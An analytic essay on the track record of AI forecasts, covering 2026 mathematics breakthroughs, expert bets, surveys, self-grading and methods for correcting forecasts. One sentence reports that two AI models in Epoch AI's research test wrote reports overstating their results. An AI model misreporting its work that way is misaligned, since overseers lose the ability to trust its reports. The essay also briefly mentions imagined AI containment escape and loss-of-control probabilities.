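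A forecaster could have been right about pretraining and still underestimated AI progress. Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but the index as a whole rose by 14. A forecaster who expected the slower rate to continue would have been 16 points too low after two years. The slower rate may also understate what pretraining alone could have achieved, because companies were putting much of their effort elsewhere.

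### What companies added to pretraining

One addition was reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, whose answers a computer can check easily. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy, so a shortage of human text matters less. But the model has to succeed occasionally for training to have anything to reinforce, so the method works best on a model that pretraining has already made fairly capable.

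Companies also let models reason for longer before answering. A model may write thousands of words of working, trying an approach, noticing a mistake and starting again. The same model can do better on a hard question by using more computing power. An early version of this approach contributed to the 2022 jump on the MATH benchmark. Google's paper on Minerva reports a score of 33.6% with one attempt per problem, and 50.3% when the researchers took the most common answer from many attempts.

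The third addition was tools. An agent can run code, search the literature, read an error message and try again, so it doesn't have to get everything right in one pass.

### Why mathematics gained most

Mathematics suits all three. For many problems, a program can compare the final answer with the correct one, and Lean can check a formal proof line by line. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. After 500 attempts, it has a 99% chance of at least one correct proof, and Lean can identify it. A model that wrote 500 business plans might also produce an excellent one, but someone would have to read them all and still couldn't be sure which it was. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, customers or clinical trials.

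The gains within mathematics were uneven. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI before the big results of 2026 that models were already better than he was at proving inequalities, where they could explore by writing code. They were much weaker in his own fields, algebraic geometry and number theory. He thought they mostly looked for something close to the answer in the literature and added one or two steps.

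### Expectations and results

AI won its first Olympiad gold in July 2025. In 2026 it moved from contest problems to ones that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades:

- In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.
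- On August 1 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes that each cost less than $2,000, by OpenAI's account, but that the company didn't say how many other problems its model had failed to solve.
- In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. It is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million.
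- On October 6 OpenAI released 372 results, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answers to certain problems.
- On November 20 Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. It came as 17 million lines of Lean, which independent mathematicians checked with several programs by the next day, as Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports.

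The Unique Games proof is good evidence that AI did more than find and combine old results. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, told Aaronson that the paper was horribly written but introduced a completely new kind of code, a mathematical object that such proofs rely on.

Several groups had recorded forecasts about the Millennium problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of LEAP's experts. The other forecasts below come from Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* and two Metaculus questions, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) and *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024).

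| Date of forecast | Question | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem by the end of 2029 (Manifold) | 31% |
| 2025 | AI solves one, or substantially assists, by 2040 (LEAP experts) | 60% |
| November 2025 | AI solves the next one to fall (Metaculus) | 38% |
| November 2025 | Date of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Metaculus) | December 2059 |
| June 2026 | Date when AI working alone solves one and a journal publishes it (Metaculus) | December 2035 |

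The LEAP forecast looks better than it was, because a long deadline can hide a large error about speed. An expert who said 60% loses only 0.7 bits on the logarithmic score, but that 60% covered about fifteen years. Spread evenly, it implies a 6% chance in any one year, and AI solved Navier–Stokes about a year after the survey. An expert who had given 6% for the first year would have lost about four bits. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter of them above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

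The same error is clearer in their FrontierMath forecast. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, but AI passed that score in 2026.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret because only 17 people had answered and waiting for a journal adds time. Still, the median date was six months later than the previous November's median of June 2035, even though the unit distance disproof came out in between. A change in who answered could explain a shift that small, but there is no sign that the group reacted to the disproof.

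People closer to the subject were also surprised. On August 12, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (Howlett) correctly explained that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. The proof arrived 100 days later. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) recalls a dinner the night before the announcement at which someone supposed that a proof was still several years away. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that, a week earlier, forecasters had predicted a proof in 2035.

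Some of these questions depend on Alpöge's role. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credited Claude with a crucial late suggestion. Claude's contribution easily counts as substantial assistance, which is what LEAP asked about, but Claude didn't work alone.

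### A mathematician's bet

Litt's views are the most useful record of what a skeptical expert thought, because he explained them repeatedly and put money on them. In March 2025 he bet against Tamay Besiroglu, who had lost the 2022 bet against rapid progress and was now betting on it. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms. AI had until March 2030 to become capable of producing number theory papers as good as those in *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top mathematics journals, without detailed guidance and for at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt would be the judge. He risked $750 to win $250, which made sense only if he put AI's chance at 25% or less.

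That July, after the Olympiad golds, he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed possible obstacles, including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, and added that some or all of them might soon disappear. He denied only that the proof was clearly coming, a weaker claim than predicting that it wouldn't come.

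Litt made a more testable claim to Epoch AI. He said the biggest obstacle was that models couldn't do any task that takes a person six months, and that he would expect high-quality mathematics once they could do software projects of that length. He didn't think mathematics was special in this respect. But OpenAI's model solved Navier–Stokes in 88 hours. The time a problem takes people was a poor guide to how long it takes a machine. Litt had said in the same interview that he distrusted human solving time as a measure of difficulty.

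By February 2026, Litt expected to lose the bet. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reproduces his statement that he had misjudged the existing models, let alone the next ones. He conceded in August, less than 18 months into the five-year bet, although *Annals* had not yet accepted an AI-written paper.

He explains this kind of error in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. He had expected models to do mathematics in a more human way, so that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, they did a narrow part of the work extremely well. Some of the abilities they lacked were easier to add than he expected, and others were unnecessary because vast knowledge could substitute for them. His list of missing skills was largely accurate, but he wrongly assumed that a system would need all of a mathematician's skills to produce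 the same results.

Traders on Besiroglu's market were closer than Litt. They gave AI a 63% chance in October 2025, 56% in December and 63% again in April 2026. Domain experts had forecast AI progress better than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, but the most relevant expertise there was in AI. Litt knew far more than the traders about what mathematical research demands of people, which may have made it harder for him to imagine how AI might do it differently. One market is weak evidence for that, since Manifold attracts people who expect fast progress.

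### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year in five fields, enough to show whether mathematics was typical. In each field, she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by then and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She scored the forecasts on August 13 in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Field | 80% task | Status in August | 20% task | Status in August |
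|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at *Slay the Spire 2* as often as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 | Far off |
| Video | Turn one paragraph into a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done, but possible by December |
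| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Done "in spirit" |

Cotra judged that AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, a bit ahead in games and game design, and roughly on track in logistics and video. Overall, she thought the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities still look good. She expected AI to manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and by mid-August it had managed about three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. If the four-minute video arrives by December, the totals will match her expectations.

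Ten tasks are too few to show much about calibration, though. Cotra chose them partly because they were easy to specify, which she thinks also makes them easier for AI. She also had two models, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, do much of the scoring, and they scored the birthday party differently. The mathematics paper is also open to interpretation, because several people told her AI could find the result but not explain it well enough to publish.

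Easy checking doesn't fully explain which skills AI gains quickly. A program can check who won a game, yet AI hadn't made rapid progress at *Slay the Spire 2*. Even with software designed for the game, the best-documented agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels up. Cotra's terms ruled out training a model on the game beforehand, so the test was how well AI learns something new as it goes along. Reinforcement learning on millions of solved problems doesn't directly provide that ability.

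Her numerical forecasts were too low. She expected METR's 50% time horizon to grow from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of roughly 40 hours. Her median implies a doubling about every five months, which she soon recognized as too slow. By November, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by 20 points, which was in line with her own estimate from the tasks but more than the 15 points she expected for the whole year.

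In Planned Obsolescence, she also estimated the chances of more extreme outcomes by the end of 2026. She gave a 10% chance to near-complete automation of AI research, defined as the leading company being able to dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its pace. She gave 5% to AI that outperforms the top human expert in every field, 2.5% to AI that could maintain itself and grow without people, and 0.5% to an irrecoverable loss of control. Her median forecasts outside capabilities were $110 billion in annualized revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, 2% of Americans naming technology as the top issue, and optimism about AI leading pessimism by four points.

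### Patel's change of mind

Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's progress in mathematics changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

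His argument starts from evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Patel then argues that current AI is better suited to AI research than to mathematics. He concedes the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. This matters a great deal in mathematics, because the purpose of a proof is largely to improve people's understanding. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model. Patel thinks such recipes often come from persistence and combining ideas from neighboring areas, which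 AI does well. His example is the transformer. Researchers had most of the ingredients before 2017, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes they could have invented it two years earlier.

The example is less helpful than it looks, because Douglas already knows which ingredients to combine. In 2015 a researcher faced thousands of possible combinations and had to train a model to test each one. The analogy with mathematics is weakest on checking results. Lean can check a proof conclusively for very little money, but a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out can be extremely expensive.

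Patel doesn't extend his argument to office work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he repeats his long-held view that models learn too poorly on the job to automate it. He expects automated AI research to remove that limitation, so nearly everything in his forecast for 2030 depends on the step from mathematics to AI research.

### Tests of open-ended research

Two studies have tested that step more directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results.

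This is awkward for Patel's view because the task was the kind he expects AI to do well. It had a clear goal and a measurable result, and it didn't require the models to find a profound new question. However, it was only one task, and both models have since had successors. Epoch AI tried two newer models, which did better without fully solving it, but these models had already been exposed to the human method. Their higher scores could therefore reflect better research ability or just recall of that method. Tests based on any published method will eventually have this problem.

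Kirgis and colleagues avoided it in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) by using two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions is a small sample, and authors may judge work on their own subject harshly. Still, the agents failed at judging whether an experiment supports a conclusion, which the mathematical evidence doesn't cover.

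Neither study contradicts METR's finding about Anthropic. AI can double a team's pace on well-defined tasks while people choose the tasks and discard bad results. Showing that the pace would hold without those people would require a separate argument.

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, and a median of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of that explosion above 50%. On a logarithmic score, Kokotajlo will beat Erdil by at least 1.3 bits if it happens and lose by at least 0.7 bits if it doesn't. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil's forecast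 would hardly have counted as skeptical a few years ago.

### Could anyone have seen the change coming?

A 2025 forecast based only on the limits of pretraining was already out of date, because newer methods were public by then. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which used reinforcement learning to write proofs in Lean, helped earn a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September. In December, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, and named agents, synthetic data and more computing at run time as possible successors.

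A few people saw the direction before the products appeared. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a June 2024 essay that models would gain a great deal from tools and more time to think, even without getting larger. Forecasters in 2021 had much less evidence. They could have known that reinforcement learning had mastered Go, where a program can check who won, but not when it would work on language models or how well. Many other ideas that seemed promising at the time failed.

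Someone who can't predict a new method can still estimate the chance of one. A trader on Besiroglu's market came close to doing this, writing that AI would need a completely different approach to produce 25 pages of original mathematics without a mistake. The trader suggested complete integration with Lean and put the probability in single digits, identifying the right change but treating it as an obstacle. Suppose the chance of success was 5% with the old approach and 60% with Lean, and that integration by 2030 had a 50% chance. The overall chance is then half of 5% plus half of 60%, or about 33%.

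The possibility of a new method mostly raises the upper end of a forecast, and the average with it, because companies seldom keep a method that makes their models worse. The lower end depends on other things, such as shortages of money or computing power. A forecaster in 2024 who expected the index to rise by 6 points a year would have done better with a range of perhaps 4 to 16 than with one of 0 to 12, although both are 12 points wide.

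Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters monitor for sudden breaks as well as extend trends, and decide in advance which events should prompt them to reconsider a forecast. One of their examples is AI completing software projects of several weeks without help. Litt's threshold was six-month projects, but he changed his mind because of mathematics first, so forecasters should watch several fields at once.

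## Unclear questions and generous grading

Choosing in advance which events should change a forecast only helps if people can later agree whether those events happened. Suppose someone predicts that AI agents won't be "reliable" by the end of next year. The prediction looks right if the best agent completes 60% of its tasks, but the forecaster can still call it right at 95% by pointing to the remaining 5%. These outcomes imply very different rates of progress, but neither gives the forecaster a reason to reconsider. A more useful prediction would name a set of tasks, a success rate and a date.

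Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, ran into this problem when grading his own predictions. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than always saying 50%. Most of the forecasts had objective targets, but one concerned "impressive" progress, and Brundage had forgotten to specify how to evaluate some others about Atari games. He asked two specialists to help him with the grading. Only because most of the forecasts were clear enough to grade could he learn that he had done best in areas he knew well or where he could extrapolate from numbers, and worse where he had relied on a few enthusiastic experts.

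### All tasks and all occupations

The wording of a question can also change people's forecasts. The best evidence comes from three surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace and others at AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They contacted people who had recently published at leading AI conferences and received 352, 738 and 2,778 replies, which are response rates of 21%, 17% and 15%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third.

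Most respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group estimated when machines would be able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of all tasks | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of all tasks | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
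| 10% chance of all occupations | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of all occupations | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% dates for occupations are 69 to 104 years later than those for tasks, even though machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several possibilities. People answered the occupation question after estimating dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after naming a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles, such as physical work. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have been thinking about adoption, despite the 2023 instructions.

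The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen by fixed dates, such as 10 or 20 years away. Both formats describe the same beliefs, but in 2023 the first group's 50% date for all tasks was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. The published date of 2047 is based on equal weight for both groups, because nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts.

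A group's score can depend on how the question is asked. Levermore (2023), in a review of the first survey for AI Impacts, gives the example of AI composing a top-40 song. Researchers asked for a year gave a 50% chance of this within 10 years, while those asked for the chance within 10 years gave 27.5%. If AI does this within 10 years, the first answer gets a Brier score of 0.25 and the second gets 0.53.

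The questions stayed the same between the last two surveys, so wording doesn't explain the change in answers. In about a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for all tasks and 48 years earlier for all occupations. Over the previous six years, the all-tasks date had moved by only one year. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but respondents from the original two gave answers very similar to those of the full sample.

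Expectations for particular tasks changed much less. The expected dates for the 32 milestones in both surveys moved one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. The researchers may have become more confident that progress would continue after those milestones. It seems at least as likely that many had only a rough impression of when human-level AI would arrive, and that a year of exciting news changed it.

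### How the milestone forecasts turned out

The researchers' forecasts for particular milestones at first looked very good. In February 2023, Levermore judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey. The researchers had expected about 9 by then. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse, between 0.26 and 0.29, if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long or to arrive 1.5 times as fast.

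However, 31% of the milestones came true, and someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known that share in 2016, and Levermore's method of rounding the forecasts down probably made the researchers' score slightly worse. The score is decent evidence that they judged the overall pace well, but weak evidence that they knew which abilities would come first.

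The later survey did much worse. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compares the median dates from 2016 and 2022 with what happened. These are some of his examples:

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
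| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by the time he checked |
| Beat the best *Angry Birds* players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by the time he checked |

By Alexander's count, the 2016 group was too early on six milestones and too late on six. The 2022 group was too late on all nine that had happened, and eight of those fell outside its 90% range. Some of the nine had happened before the survey, so respondents gave future dates for things AI could already do. They may have assumed that a question about an existing ability must mean something harder. But they did no better on five milestones that Alexander's judges thought ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected these to take four to ten years.

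Alexander suspects that people chose a delay that sounded reasonable rather than a date. In both surveys, respondents put easy-sounding tasks about three years away and moderately hard ones five to ten. Someone who always says "six years" will look brilliant if asked six years before the event and foolish if asked just before it. The surveys were six years apart, and the median milestone date moved three years later between them, halfway between the zero years expected if forecasters kept the same dates and the six expected if they kept the same delays.

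The 2016 group's most striking success also depends on how the question was worded. Alexander is impressed that the group predicted AI would be able to write high-school essays in exactly 2023, but that date comes only from the people who named a year. Grace and colleagues combined the answers to both versions of the question and reported 2026.

The graders also disagree. Levermore didn't think AI had met the essay milestone by February 2023. Alexander counts transcribing speech and filming a scene from a new angle as achieved when grading the 2016 forecasts, but not when grading the 2022 ones. Counting them in both cases would have made the 2022 group look even worse.

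For mathematics, the misses are too large for such details to matter. In 2023, the researchers gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems fit for a top journal within 22 years, and of solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. AI solved Navier–Stokes less than three years later. The question required a solution "without more input from humans", and Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, describes crucial contributions from people as well as AI. A strict grader might therefore wait for another problem, but the Unique Games proof came a month after Navier–Stokes.

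### A vote share reported as a probability

An unclear question can also make its answers hard to interpret. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute first reported its LEAP panel's predicted vote share for the "rapid" scenario as a probability.

The same predicted vote share can come from very different beliefs. Suppose one member is certain that the panel will split evenly over the rapid scenario. Another sees a 50% chance of progress so fast that everyone chooses it, and a 50% chance of progress so slow that nobody does. Both could reasonably answer 50%, and a reader couldn't tell from that answer which belief a member held.

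One of the researchers defended the method because it let the institute reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. But the institute did correct its wording, according to *Introducing LEAP*.

A separate argument was about the slow scenario, in which AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, book a family vacation and, in some homes, load the dishwasher. One critic thought this was close to human-level AI and objected that members had no option for less progress. The researcher replied that members only had to choose the scenario that matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He or she added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. If people disagree that much about a description, two members who choose it may expect very different futures.

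### People who grade themselves

Even clear forecasts have to be graded fairly. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, has claimed that 86% of his predictions were correct. Luu graded the same predictions and found that 7% were. The difference comes from the standard each used for calling a prediction correct.

Luu says that futurists often count a prediction as successful when only part of it came true, or when it took two to twenty times as long as they had said. Such grading may be fair for judging whether someone understood the general direction of technology, but not for judging forecasts of its pace, because the date is part of the claim. Luu is a severe critic of futurists, and another strict grader might not arrive at exactly 7%, but 86% is not a useful measure of how well Kurzweil predicted when things would happen.

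Gary Marcus graded his own forecasts for 2025 and counted 16 of 17 "high confidence" predictions as correct. He had published the list beforehand, so he could not choose the predictions afterwards. Some were also easy to check, such as the prediction that human-level AI would not arrive that year. *2025 in AI predictions*, which graded many people's forecasts, gave his prediction about his bet with Brundage the same grade he did.

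Other items in Marcus's summary are much harder to grade. He wrote that GPT-5 was "underwhelming" and that agents had not turned out to be reliable, and an optimist could dispute either claim. "High confidence" isn't a probability, so his record has no Brier score. Without knowing how many of the 17 predictions a well-informed optimist would have got wrong, we can't tell whether he got 16 right because he forecasts well or because he chose safe predictions. He expected to do less well in 2026, because he thought the field had become more open to new ideas.

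*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, an outside audit by davegoldblatt, covered far more claims but checked them less carefully. Davegoldblatt had Claude and ChatGPT extract 2,218 claims from 474 of Marcus's posts and score them against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. Marcus did best on claims about specific technical faults. The models scored 57% of his 120 claims about AI inventing facts as supported, and 41% of his 63 claims about an AI bubble as contradicted.

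In a Hacker News discussion copied on Frontpage, davegoldblatt conceded that no person had checked the verdicts and that the main set had no record of the evidence behind each one. He also had no good answer to the problem of language models judging claims about language models. One reader pointed out that many of the "supported" claims were vague, obvious or matters of opinion. One of these claims was that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand.

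The bigger problem is that the audit gives every claim the same weight. Someone could make nine correct remarks about chatbots' mistakes, wrongly conclude from them that AI has stopped improving, and score 90%. Many of the claims are about the present, so the audit can't measure forecasting accuracy. It is more useful as an index of what Marcus said and when, for checking his forecasts by hand.

### What counts as half right

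The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, is a better example of self-grading. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them as hits, partials or misses. The report's accuracy page lists 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025.

The treatment of partials makes a large difference, especially for the most recent predictions.

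| | Partials count as misses | Partials count as half | Partials count as hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 69 predictions | 48% | 57% | 67% |
| The 10 made in 2025 | 20% | 45% | 70% |

The State of AI Report publishes the first two totals but not the third. It also keeps each prediction's original wording and explains each grade, so readers can disagree. For example, it predicted a backlash against data centers that would affect the 2026 elections. Data centers did become a campaign issue, but the report gave the forecast only a partial grade because it had also predicted an effect on the results.

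Most of the misses were about timing. In 2023 the authors predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. A year later they counted this as a miss, although it soon came true. Luu found that futurists did the opposite and rounded up.

The predictions have no probabilities, so nobody can check the authors' calibration. The authors also chose the questions, and they say most concern unlikely events, so their 48% is hard to compare with anyone else's figure. But their record shows that forecasters can grade themselves without being generous. AI Futures Project likewise reported that events had fallen behind its own scenario.

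### Moving the goalposts

Another way to avoid admitting a mistake is to replace the test once AI has passed it. Aaronson, a computer scientist, calls this a "shell game". A skeptic says nobody ever doubted AI would do the latest thing, promises to reconsider when it does something else, and then says the same again when it does.

Aaronson includes himself among the people who were wrong. He recalls that in 2006 he and many colleagues thought a sudden AI takeover was implausible because clear warning signs would come first. They imagined AI agents escaping containment and hacking websites, and then AI solving Millennium Prize problems. Writing in September 2026, just after the Navier–Stokes result, he thought these signs had arrived. He believes that if he had seen the latest news in 2006, he would have taken it as the start of a radical transformation, so he thinks he has to accept that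 conclusion now.

His account would be stronger with a dated record, since he is reconstructing what he and his colleagues would have said twenty years ago. But he is admitting a mistake, which makes it less likely that he is misremembering in his own favor.

A good reply to the general complaint about revising tests is that some tests turn out to measure the wrong thing. Chess was one of them. Anyone who used it as the test for human-level AI and refused to revise it after Deep Blue's victory in 1997 would have had to conclude that human-level AI had arrived.

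A revision is reasonable if the forecaster admits that the prediction failed, explains why the test was a poor measure, and names the next test before seeing its result. Daniel Litt did most of this when he conceded his bet about mathematics papers and explained which assumptions had been wrong. Someone who lost the same bet and then said that mathematics had never mattered would be playing what Aaronson calls a shell game.

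People can avoid conceding that a prediction failed by changing its date, just as they can by changing the test. Luu compares Kurzweil, who kept predicting extremely fast progress, with Ed Zitron, who keeps predicting that progress will stop. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil predicted unlimited lifespans by 2011. When events contradict either kind of prediction, it is easy to make a similar one with a later date.

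### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Writing down the test with an opponent makes it much harder to change later. On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Brundage agreed on ten tasks, taken mostly from Marcus's earlier essays. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

- Follow a new film, explain its characters and plot twists, and know when to laugh.
- Answer similar questions about a new novel.
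- Write engaging obituaries and short biographies of *New York Times* quality, without invented facts.
- Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve its puzzles.
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
- Write Pulitzer-caliber fiction and nonfiction with little or no human help.
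- Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help.
- Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human help.
- Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. But both men have promised to donate their money whatever happens, so each risks only the choice of charity. The odds are therefore weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than they would be in an ordinary bet.

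The odds are also demanding for this many tasks. If AI had an 80% chance at each task, and the tasks were independent, it would have only a 68% chance of completing at least eight of the ten. Success on one task probably makes success on others more likely, which changes that figure, but Brundage still loses if AI fails more than two. Even if AI completes the first six, it must also complete two of the last four, and Marcus and Brundage think those four would challenge the most capable people.

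"Engaging" and "Oscar-caliber" are as vague as "reliable". Marcus and Brundage therefore leave the decision to a panel of judges whom both sides accept. The judges can consult anyone they like and take months to decide. The panel also guards against the opposite problem, in which a forecaster predicts events correctly but loses on a technicality in the wording. Prediction-market traders have a vulgar slang term for such forecasters, according to *Mantic Monday* on Astral Codex Ten.

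The judges will ask whether AI could do a task at a reasonable cost. The suggested figure is $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A task can therefore count even if no company has tried it. Some tailoring is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

The two sides have already clarified the task on proofs, after Litt raised concerns about it. The task originally covered any proof in the mathematical literature, but a computer can't check a proof that relies on results nobody has yet put into formal language. The new version covers only proofs that build entirely or almost entirely on existing formal libraries, and it requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas. This was a sensible way to change the test because both sides knew about the change well before the deadline.

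At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". *2025 in AI predictions* also put the total below four, but said AI might pass the reading task. One commenter thought Claude Opus 4.5 could probably write the 10,000 lines of code as well.

These counts predate the mathematical results of 2026. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written in Lean, so AI is probably much closer to passing the proof task, although that task requires translating other people's papers. The 2026 discoveries also strengthen Brundage's case on the Nobel-caliber task, but the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and how much human help to allow.

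Marcus helped write the tasks but couldn't say whether AI had done four of them or none. The difference didn't matter while the total was far below eight. If the total is close to eight at the end of 2027, the result could depend on what three or four judges think of a screenplay.

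## Which corrections work

Forecasters can learn from fair grading that something went wrong, but their next forecast will improve only if they change their methods. People have proposed at least six such changes, each aimed at a different error.

| Correction | Error it targets | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a measured trend | Expecting less change than the data imply | Extend the past rate, then adjust for stated reasons |
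| Take the median of many forecasts | One person's mistakes | Collect separate forecasts and use the middle one |
| Widen the range | Overconfidence | Compare past ranges with outcomes and stretch new ones to match |
| Structure the disagreement | Arguing without knowing where the views differ | Have opponents look for a question whose answer would move them |
| Revise in public on a schedule | Clinging to an old forecast or quietly dropping it | Publish dated updates with reasons |
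| Use AI forecasters | Limits on human time and attention | Have AI systems research the question and combine their answers |

Much of the evidence comes from questions about elections, prices and wars. It may not carry over to AI, since superforecasters with strong records on such questions still made large errors in the 2022 tournament.

### Starting from a measured trend

Trend extrapolation beat individual forecasters across all the tournament's topics, and better evidence now comes from questions about AI alone. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the LEAP panel forecast the longest software task, as measured by METR, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The first three rows below give the median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).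 The last two extend the 1.5 hours at the growth rates METR has reported for its 50%-success horizon.

| Forecast | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours |
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 3.4 hours |
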